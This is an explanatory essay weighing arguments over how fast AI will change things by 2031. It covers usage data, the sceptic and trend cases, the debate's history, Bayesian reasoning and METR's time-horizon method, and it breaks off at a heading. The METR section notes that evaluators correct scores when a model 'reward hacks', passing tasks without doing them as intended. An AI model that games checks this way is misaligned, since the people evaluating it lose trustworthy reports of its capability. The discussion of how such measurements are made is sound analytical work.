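# Is near-term AI change overstated or underrated? The evidence from current uses and from trends

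## What the two sides disagree about

People who follow artificial intelligence disagree about how much it will change over the next few years. Some think companies and enthusiasts overstate what is coming, and point to the ordinary things people do with chatbots and the errors the systems still make. Others think most people expect too little because they judge AI by what it does today and overlook how quickly it has improved.

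Both sides could find evidence in events from late 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He worked on it with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

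Most people use AI for more ordinary tasks. In a February 2026 survey of US adults, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% reported using chatbots to search for information, and 38% of those with jobs reported using them for tasks at work. In figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, practical advice is the largest category of user requests at 28.1%, while writing accounts for 21% and coding help for 4.6%, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). About two thirds of writing requests in an earlier study were for editing, summarizing, translating or critiquing existing text, according to The Hustle's *Most people use ChatGPT for 'practical guidance'*. The current OpenAI figures cover only accounts that individuals manage, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), so they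 leave out companies' own accounts, where programming is probably much more common.

The US job market had not collapsed by November 2026, when unemployment stood at 4.0%. However, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the rate fell only because some 178,000 people left the workforce. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong", while others were alarmed.

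Those who think AI is underrated start from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and how few people expected it. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, still projected a proof in the 2040s in July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz concedes that many Metaculus users don't update their old forecasts, so the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including AI research.

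Sceptics see the same proof as a special case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of today's AI, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) objected that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that he and Claude had relied on Lean and on a vast library of formal mathematics that has no counterpart in medicine or business. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

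The point about human guidance is the weaker of the two. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge describes setting up the approach himself and then watching Claude outpace him near the end. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, also notes from press coverage that most of the several hundred results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. The point about checking is harder to dismiss, since there is no equivalent of Lean for work such as contract negotiations. Sceptics can also cite the usage figures and the unemployment rate, arguing that if machines can do the hardest intellectual work, one would expect some sign of it in what people do all day. Their opponents can answer that both measures describe the present, while the argument is about 2028 or 2031.

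### Three separate claims

"AI is overhyped" can mean at least three things. It can mean that progress in AI capability will slow down or stop. Capability is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. It can also mean that diffusion will be slow, so that even though the systems may keep improving, most offices, hospitals and schools will take a long time to make much of them. Diffusion is the spread of actual use through people and organisations, including the changes in work they need to make before they benefit. It differs from deployment, which is only putting a capability into a product that people can use. Finally, it can mean that AI's effects will be small, with little change to output, jobs and daily life whatever AI can do and however many people use it.

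The claims are logically independent. Each of the eight combinations describes a view that a sensible person could hold about the next five years.

| Capability | Use | Effects | What a holder of this view expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| stalls | spreads slowly | small | The boom fades and most people move on |
| stalls | spreads slowly | large | A few uses of today's systems, in war or fraud for example, do great damage |
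| stalls | spreads fast | small | Everyone has a chatbot, much as everyone has a spellchecker |
| stalls | spreads fast | large | Institutions come to depend on faulty tools |
| keeps rising | spreads slowly | small | Remarkable systems exist, and most workplaces look the same in 2031 |
| keeps rising | spreads slowly | large | A handful of heavy users, such as AI companies or armies, change the world for everyone else |
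| keeps rising | spreads fast | small | People use very able systems daily, but the tasks AI cannot do hold back the total |
| keeps rising | spreads fast | large | Society changes radically within a few years |

Real commentators hold the positions in these rows, including some of the odder ones. David Karpf, a scholar of political communication who describes himself as an AI sceptic, worries about technology entering critical social systems before anyone has fixed its flaws. His example in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that American police departments bought to locate gunfire. The departments spent millions on it even though it kept making too many errors to be relied on. Someone with this worry expects AI to have large consequences because they doubt that it works well enough.

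The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet by 2025 it had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). Someone who had correctly predicted rapid adoption of AI in medicine would have been wrong to infer that radiologists would lose their jobs.

Evidence for one claim therefore seldom settles another. The Riemann proof is evidence about capability, but it is almost no help in predicting how soon an insurance firm will reorganise its claims department. An unemployment rate of 4% is evidence about effects so far, and it is compatible with any rate of progress in the laboratory.

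### Basic terms

"Near-term" here means roughly one to five years from December 2026, or up to the end of 2031. The timeframe matters because some people who expect little change by 2031 expect a great deal by 2050.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so the models that qualify change every few months. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix. An AI agent is a model that receives a goal, chooses steps towards it, uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and checks the results, continuing until it finishes or stops without finishing.

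Much of the case for fast change rests on doubling times, meaning how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A quantity with doubling time *d* grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over a time *t*. Over five years, it grows nearly sixfold if the doubling time is two years, 32-fold if it is one year, and 1,024-fold if it is six months. Two people can therefore agree that something is growing exponentially and still expect quite different outcomes by 2031.

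Charts of such growth usually use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A slowdown is easy to spot because the line becomes less steep. But a thousandfold increase can look like a gentle slope. On an ordinary scale, the same data stay near the bottom of the chart for years and then rise steeply, so the early growth is hard to see.

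A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance that it happens before a given date. One outcome rarely proves such a forecast wrong, because events with a 30% chance do sometimes happen. But one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they give a 30% chance will happen.

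Extreme forecasts are easier to fault. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, when asked how likely an effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis was to succeed within a 40-day window, answered 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. A single miss at those odds is strong evidence of overconfidence. Claude's biggest mistake was to overlook the hint in the question that somebody might already have found a proof. Forecasters can also err by revising their estimates too much. In the week after the proof, prediction markets, where people bet money on future events, implied a chance above 50% that someone would settle P versus NP, the central open question of theoretical computer science, before 2028. The week before, they had implied 5%. Mowshowitz thinks the earlier price was too low but still calls the jump an overreaction.

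### A short history of the quarrel

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within days a million people had tried it, and many posted examples of its fluency and its blunders on social media. The blogger Scott Alexander had already described this pattern that year as an "AI hype cycle", in which a company shows off a new model, a critic finds trivial tasks it fails at and concludes that those tasks need real intelligence, a bigger model then does them, and the critic finds harder ones.

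Alexander's description reached a wider audience through the technology journalist Casey Newton. In December 2024, after a conference of AI researchers and policy people in Berkeley, Newton divided critics of AI into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. The first, mostly outsiders, held that AI "is fake and sucks". On Newton's account, they believed that language models cannot lead to superintelligence, that making them bigger had begun to bring smaller gains, that these limits were permanent, and that the industry would never earn back its investment. The second camp, mostly people who build or study the systems, held that AI is "real and dangerous". Newton joined the second. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the following year, and uses ranging from scam detection to restoring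 a patient's lost voice. He also noted that GPT-4 had correctly answered old prompts from Marcus that the earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed. Marcus replied that companies train new models on published examples, and that the models still fail on slight variations of them.

Objections came within days. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, argued that Newton had misjudged who the sceptics were and what they believed. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) sorted them into groups. Simon Willison, a programmer whom Riley had placed among the "technical" sceptics, counted at least nine groups when he summarised the essay in his link blog on 11 December 2024. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet doubted that more data and computing power would be enough for human-level intelligence, but many in their group were fairly optimistic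 about other routes. Teachers worried that students would let chatbots do their thinking, a worry that makes no sense if the technology is fake. Writers and artists feared for human culture. Riley asked of one group after another whether its members thought AI was fake or worthless, and answered no. Marcus complained separately, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that Newton had not engaged with his arguments about the limits of language models.

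Riley had the stronger argument about classification. Newton's description of the first camp combines a claim about capability with one about profits, and many of the people he had in mind accepted neither in that form. But Newton's complaint about track records still holds, since critics had repeatedly cited particular failures as signs of a deep limit, and later models had overcome them. Karpf agreed, but pointed out that enthusiasts had also been wrong about how soon models would stop inventing facts, and about GPT-5. They had expected it by the summer of 2024, and had expected it to be as large a leap as GPT-4.

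GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025. Users complained that it was only a little better than what they had, and some asked for an older model back. Sceptics took the reception as a sign that progress was slowing. But most of those users were comparing GPT-5 with models a few months old, not with the GPT-4 of March 2023, so their disappointment is a poor measure of the pace of progress since 2023.

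Opinion shifted again in 2026, largely because of results in mathematics. According to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and hundreds of further solutions in October, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to remember the Riemann result as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. De Toffoli and Duede disagree because they think a proof ought to give people understanding, and that this one so far gives none. The columnist Wolfgang Munchau extended the argument to employment in *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job* (2026), though he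 allowed that mathematicians themselves would keep their jobs.

The sceptical case had also shifted. In 2024, much of it was about whether language models could reason. By November 2026, Marcus was mainly arguing that success in mathematics would not carry over to fields without formal checking, that the systems were still too untrustworthy for many applications, and that they did not earn enough to justify the investment.

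### The main parties

Besides Marcus, the most cited voices on the cautious side are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University who wrote the 2025 paper "AI as Normal Technology". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, the small research group that produced AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid change. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, have written widely read essays on the pace of progress. Two research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, produce many of the measurements that the others debate. Professional and amateur forecasters, who are found on both sides, put numbers and dates on their expectations.

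## The argument from present uses and the argument from trends

Most of the disagreement rests on two short arguments, one from present uses and one from trends. Writers on both sides tend to leave out steps, which the versions here include.

### The arguments step by step

For the argument from present uses, a good recent source is Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*. He accepts that AI coding tools have improved a great deal and that programmers whose judgement he trusts find them useful. He calls this an "interesting, but bounded, phenomenon". The wider future that AI companies describe is, to him, vaporware, the trade's word for a product that a company announces but never delivers. With some help from other sceptics, the case runs as follows:

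1. Four years after ChatGPT came out, most people use AI for ordinary tasks, and it still makes errors that oblige someone to check its work.
2. Companies and users have had every reason to look for bigger uses. If the systems could support them, more would have appeared by now.
3. The obstacles are lasting ones. New models arrive every few months, and people still have to supply context, judgement and checking.
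4. People in the industry have often said that a technology was a few years away, and have often been wrong by decades.
5. AI will therefore probably bring limited change over the next few years.

Julian Schrittwieser put the opposing case in September 2025 in an essay called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". According to the trade news site PPC Land, he relied on two sets of tests. METR measures how long a software task can be, in terms of the time skilled people need for it, before a model fails half the time. That length had gone from one hour to more than two in about seven months. OpenAI's GDPval compares models with experienced professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the best model came close to matching them. Schrittwieser projected that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match experts across many industries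 by the end of that year. His argument, with its unstated steps added, is this:

1. The abilities that researchers measure have grown exponentially for several years.
2. The computing power and the improvements in method behind that growth are still increasing.
3. Nobody has strong evidence that the growth will stop within the next few years.
4. The measured tasks resemble valuable work closely enough that progress on them brings progress on the work.
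5. Systems that can do far more of this work will change the economy and daily life soon after they exist.
6. AI will therefore probably bring much more change than people expect if they judge by what it does today.

### Testing the trend argument

Schrittwieser compared commentary on AI with the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists "kept treating it as a remote possibility" although the trend already pointed to a pandemic. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, makes the same comparison and credits it to the philosopher Will MacAskill. When there were about 300 known cases outside China, reporters cautioned that the virus was no cause for alarm yet, while people who looked at the doubling time expected millions.

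People misjudge exponential growth. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Kucharski gives a rule of thumb that something growing by *x*% a week doubles in roughly 72/*x* weeks, so at 10% a week it doubles about every seven weeks. He also suggests that people who fail to imagine exponential growth later avoid remembering that they failed, and he recommends writing predictions down.

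The comparison with Covid shows that something small today need not stay small, but it helps much less in judging whether AI's growth will continue. Epidemics grow by a well-known mechanism, in which infected people infect others until behaviour changes or the virus runs short of people to infect. AI improves because companies buy more chips and researchers find better methods, and either could become harder. Covid also comes to mind because it kept growing, whereas the SARS outbreak of 2003 reached more than two dozen countries but ended at about 8,000 cases. The Bentham's Newsletter essay concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid, but argues that nobody has good grounds for much confidence in a plateau either.

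Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, calls the habit of underrating AI "exponential blindness" in FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). He compares AI to a tsunami. In 2022 the sea had drawn back and most people on the beach carried on as before; by 2026 most had left, but many still believed they could ride out the wave in a high-rise. His best example is a preprint from University of Pennsylvania researchers, which argued that the apparent exponential trend in METR's data was really an S-curve about to level off. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that both kept to the exponential trend. Hammond says this effectively debunked the paper. The new results did count against an imminent plateau, but an S-curve looks exponential until it nears its bend, so they could not show how long the trend would last.

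The Bentham's Newsletter essay is also imprecise about rates. It gives a doubling time of seven months for task length, then says that something doubling twice a year grows a millionfold in a decade. At seven months the factor is about 145,000. That difference matters little over ten years, but the essay also says that progress would stay explosive if the trends slowed by a factor of five. For task length, that would mean a doubling time of 35 months, and growth over five years would fall from about 380-fold to little more than threefold. The claim holds up better for the essay's estimate that the number of AI models the world can run grows 25-fold a year, because a fifth of that speed still means nearly doubling every year.

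More recent measurements support the argument from trends. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites METR figures showing that the length of tasks AI models can handle has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Even if that pace slowed fivefold, models would be handling tasks eight to sixteen times as long after five years.

The measured tasks may not resemble real work. According to PPC Land, METR's tasks average about 3 on a 16-point scale of messiness, while everyday software engineering rates 7 or 8. GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions and take place entirely on a computer, whereas real jobs involve colleagues, incomplete requirements and software that only one company uses.

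*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, argues that such gaps can surprise forecasters because people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers cannot learn how a self-driving car behaves around emergency vehicles until it can stay in its lane, and nobody anticipated that pranksters would disable cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. By 2023 driverless cars had covered millions of miles but were still years behind schedule. People had also assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, until they built one that played well without it.

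The essay's author expected human-level AI to take decades, partly because the tests that models were then passing required no background information and only a few minutes' work. Models now do tasks that take people hours, so the objection about task length is much weaker. The objection about background information has weakened less, because a longer test can still give the model everything it needs at the start.

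The Bentham's Newsletter essay bases its most dramatic predictions, including a world economy that doubles in a year, on counting copies of AI systems as extra researchers. Once the systems are as good as human researchers, the essay argues, the research workforce in effect grows 25-fold a year. This requires AI to reach human level across research as a whole, and no doubling time for software tasks shows that it will. The essay also cites solar power, where forecasters who expected linear growth were badly wrong. But someone can predict a trend well and still doubt that it will accelerate. Ramez Naam foresaw the growth of solar power and batteries long before most people, yet in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) he is sceptical about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems and so speed up their own progress.

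### Testing the argument from present uses

In October 2025 the journalist A.J. Jacobs tried to live for 48 hours without AI and concluded that it was nearly impossible, because machine learning helps run the water supply, the electricity grid and the spam filter in his email. Karpf thinks Jacobs got this result by calling everything AI. As a narrower test, he asks whether you would notice if Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all went down for 48 hours.

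This is a fair reply to Jacobs but a poor guide to the future, because it measures how much people depend on a technology rather than what the technology can do. Most people would not have noticed a 48-hour failure of the World Wide Web in 1994. The answer also varies enormously between people, and Karpf himself says that people's views of AI depend on their circumstances. One of his examples is a joke website that ranks Bluesky users, which someone built with Claude. A programmer guessed that building it by hand would have taken more than a hundred hours. Another is an email from an AI agent offering to edit a clip of his podcast for $20. Karpf declined, but he found the pitch so well personalised that he expects a huge number of such messages to follow and to fool plenty of people. The change he calls "bounded" could therefore still do a good deal of harm.

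Reports from daily use have the same weakness. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would arrive by 2030, a reader who used these systems at work saw nothing of the kind and asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used them. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is Patel's reply. He writes that he uses them every day and has argued for a year and a half that their inability to learn makes them less productive. He agrees with much of what the reader sees at work but still expects superintelligence.

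Narayanan offers stronger evidence because he looks at software, where adoption is no longer the obstacle. In a note from September 2026, he recalls that a year earlier many people expected software output to explode, and programmers to become obsolete, once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached the point where AI does so, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. He argues that AI takes over the work people understand well enough to specify as tasks, and that people are left with the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He expects no sudden break even if AI automates all the tasks in most office jobs.

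This repairs the weakest step in the present-use argument, since one can no longer say that bigger effects are missing only because companies have yet to try. However, software is one industry, and these companies had worked this way for about a year at most. Narayanan himself calls the precedent "no guarantee", though he thinks it should be the default expectation. He also allows that AI could soon overcome the weaknesses in creativity and judgement that his group found when it tested research agents. If models learned to do the work in between, his explanation would no longer apply.

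Of the sceptics' arguments, the record of broken promises depends least on today's models. Roberto Pieraccini worked on speech recognition in the 1990s, when he and his colleagues believed that natural conversation with machines was a few years away. They kept saying so for decades, he recalls in *The AI Illusion* (Pieraccini, 2026), "with some embarrassment, because I was one of the people making the promises". Bill Gates was the most persistent. A list compiled in 2005 has him predicting at different times that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Machines met the original expectations nearly thirty years later, using a completely different technology.

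Someone who judged speech recognition in 1997 by its failures at the time would have been right about the next ten years. This is good evidence that experts' enthusiasm is a poor guide to timing. It bears less directly on Schrittwieser's argument, because he extends a measured rate of improvement, while Gates, as far as the list shows, was naming dates. Pieraccini considers language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing and says they are already changing how people work. He does not think today's systems are a repeat of the 1990s.

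He objects to how people describe them. Vendors, for example, sell teams of AI agents on the promise that many agents can do more than one. When he had a single model plan trips with the same tools and computing budget as several such teams, it did just as well. The teams added cost and more points of failure. This result is evidence against the vendors' promise, but hardly against the model's abilities.

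### Williams on direction, speed and scale

Williams's essay, written two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, is the most careful attempt to keep what is sound in both arguments. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" common among people who work on AI safety. They expect that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress. They think this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

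Williams doubts this, but he thinks sceptics have to earn the right to doubt it. A responsible sceptic, he says, accepts that AI has been improving rapidly and does not deny abilities that the systems have or are clearly about to have. Such a sceptic also does not confidently predict that progress will stall, or assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could reproduce. Williams cites evidence against his own view, including the trend in task length and METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI itself.

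His first reason for doubt is that crazy things rarely happen, so before looking at any evidence, one should give a low probability to the largest and fastest transformation in human history arriving in the next few years. As an illustration, suppose someone starts at 1% and then sees a finding that is ten times as likely if the perspective is true as if it is false. Their probability rises to about 9%, and a second, equally strong and independent finding raises it to about 50%. So even someone who starts with a low probability should take evidence into account. But longer tasks, higher benchmark scores and new mathematical proofs largely reflect the same underlying progress, and anyone who counts them as independent evidence will end up too confident.

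Writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that a person who puts the chance at 1% should think it less than 10% likely that they will ever put it at 10%. If their estimates are well calibrated, the event happens in one in ten of the cases where they reach 10%, so reaching 10% more than a tenth of the time would imply a total chance above 1%. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of rapid change. A sceptic who gave rapid change a 1% chance in 2024 and gives it 10% now has either lived through something they should have thought unlikely or started too low.

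Low starting probabilities are a stronger objection to some of the trend side's claims than to others. It would be unprecedented for an economy to double in a year, but models have become able to handle longer tasks year after year, so another such improvement would be nothing new. The full trend view also requires several claims to be true together. Someone who gives 60% to AI soon doing most AI research, 50% to superintelligence following quickly, and 40% to rapid transformation after that gives only 12% to the whole sequence, even while thinking the first step more likely than not.

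According to Williams, the best sceptical arguments suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual than enthusiasts expect, but not that AI is heading in a different direction. Narayanan's point about the work between tasks and Pieraccini's about late arrivals fit this description well, since both concern the timing and extent of change. Williams adds that he knows of no conclusive sceptical argument, so sceptics must allow that the enthusiasts might be right, and that this possibility ought to weigh heavily in collective decisions.

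The computer scientist Newport (2026) states in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that forecasts of machines smarter than people by 2030 are baseless, because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to perform to build one. Olle Häggström, her colleague at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that the same reasoning would rule out forecasting any invention, because nobody can give exact instructions for a technology before it is invented. Häggström is right that the lack of such instructions does not make a forecast baseless, but it is a reason for wide uncertainty about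 the date.

Williams's distinction supports the trend side less than his title suggests, at least for the next five years. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that AI will become more capable and more important. If the great changes come in 2050, the sceptics will have been right about nearly everything people had to decide in the meantime, even though those who expected the changes by 2031 were right about the direction.

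### What a present-day fact is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a fact about today should change someone's estimate of whether change will be fast or slow. The odds of fast change after learning the fact are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood of the fact if change were going to be fast, divided by its likelihood if change were going to be slow. A fact that is about equally likely either way should change the estimate very little, however striking it is.

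The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose someone thinks fast and slow change are equally likely. They think there is an 80% chance that people would use AI mostly for ordinary tasks if fast change were coming, and a 95% chance if slow change were. Learning that the uses are mostly ordinary raises the chance of slow change to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If they instead see two years pass without any gain in reliability, which they think is 10% likely in the fast case and 60% likely in the slow one, the chance of slow change rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 86%. The table also shows what they should conclude if they saw the opposite, with each row starting from even odds.

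| Observation | Likelihood if change will be fast | Likelihood if change will be slow | Resulting chance of slow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses are mostly ordinary | 80% | 95% | 54% |
| Uses are mostly not ordinary | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Two years pass without gains in reliability | 10% | 60% | 86% |
| Reliability improves within two years | 90% | 40% | 31% |

Ordinary uses are only weak evidence, though extraordinary ones would have been strong evidence. This is why sceptics feel that their observation ought to count for more. They can also dispute the 80%. They may say that if fast change were coming, extraordinary uses would have largely replaced ordinary ones by now, so the right figure is 40%. The chance of slow change would then be 70%.

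The higher figure is more plausible. People ask for help with the letters and recipes they need, and a much better model would not change those needs. Use also lags behind capability, as it did with electricity and the internet, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as "normal" technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). The survey finding that people mainly use chatbots to look things up is therefore almost useless for forecasting.

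Failures are more informative, provided they persist. A single mistake means little, as GPT-4's success with Marcus's old prompts showed. A failure that persists through several generations of models, while they improve at almost everything else, suggests an obstacle that the usual methods do not remove. The inability to learn from experience may be one such failure. In 2023, *The AI Progress Paradox* identified the lack of long-term memory as a problem that bigger models would not fix, and in November 2026 Patel was still citing a lack of basic learning abilities. A new method may end even such a failure abruptly, as happened in speech recognition, but forecasters cannot predict when that discovery will come by extrapolating a trend.

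Facts about use become informative where use has caught up with what the models can do, so the software companies in Narayanan's example deserve more attention than a survey of the general public. If their output stays only moderately higher for several more years while the models keep improving, the argument from present uses will be much stronger.

### Arguments from motive

Many participants set aside this evidence and ask who benefits. Schrittwieser works for Anthropic, which sells AI. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, writes that talk of AI's unprecedented power produces awe that attracts funding, and that a slowdown may also help certain companies. The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, accuses a handful of companies of using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology, and defends asking about motives under the heading "A reference check is not an ad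 hominem". The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story that the industry has imposed.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the warnings began too early for companies to have invented them to raise their share prices. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. This answer is convincing, but Alexander is defending warnings of danger, and someone can sincerely fear AI while being badly wrong about how soon it will transform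 the economy.

Sceptics face a matching charge. May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, suggests that AI threatens intellectuals' status by making their skills less valuable, and that anxiety and anger lead them to seize on whatever criticism they can find. Writers then earn attention by telling these readers what they want to hear. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, also reports that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have promoted attacks on people who warn about it. He grants that the other side has well-funded groups too.

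A motive makes testimony less informative. If an employee would praise the company's prospects whatever they were, the praise is not evidence for or against them. Motive has no bearing on data that others can check. METR does not sell models, and in the GDPval results that Schrittwieser cited, a rival's model ranked above OpenAI's on OpenAI's own test. Testimony deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's interests or argument, as with Kokotajlo's resignation, Karpf's praise for coding tools and Pieraccini's admission about his own promises.

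Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, makes a better objection to insiders, because it does not assume they are acting in bad faith. He believes that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the risk of human extinction within a decade at 10% or more, meant what he said, but complains that nobody asked how Hubinger got the number. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to a hacking incident that had already been in the news, a story Ball says he could have told himself.

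Ball goes too far in concluding that working in the industry makes people less reliable on AI in general. Employees see models months before the public does, which helps them predict what the next ones will be able to do. It helps them less in predicting how hospitals or governments will use those models. Ball's example is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Drug developers know more about the obstacles to that, and Ball describes them as reduced to "thousand-yard stares".

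## Measurements of what AI systems can do

Both arguments depend on how fast AI is improving, and the best-known evidence is a chart from METR, a research non-profit. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

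### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, and the January 2026 version has 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. A short task might be to look up a fact, and a longer one might be to train a program that sorts data into categories.

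METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR usually collects about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow worker affects less than an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no valid timings or too few successes, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

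Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which attempts each one six times. Staff look for "reward hacks" and correct the scores when they find a model has passed a task without doing it as intended. Testing one model takes at least a week or two.

For each model, METR fits a curve to these results. If *p*(*t*) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people *t* minutes, the curve has the form

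ln[ *p*(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*)) ] = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number *α* reflects how able the model is. Each doubling of task length lowers the left side by *β*, so a larger *β* means the model's chances fall faster as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. At 80%, the odds are four to one and the left side is ln 4, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((*α* − ln 4)/*β*) minutes.

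Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. The formula gives it these chances:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, and on the same curve the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the others, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar. That is a reasonable guess, but how short the 99% horizon is now also matters to someone who needs a system to be right 99 times in 100.

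Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and calculates the doubling time from the slope. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a rising line.

### What the number does not mean

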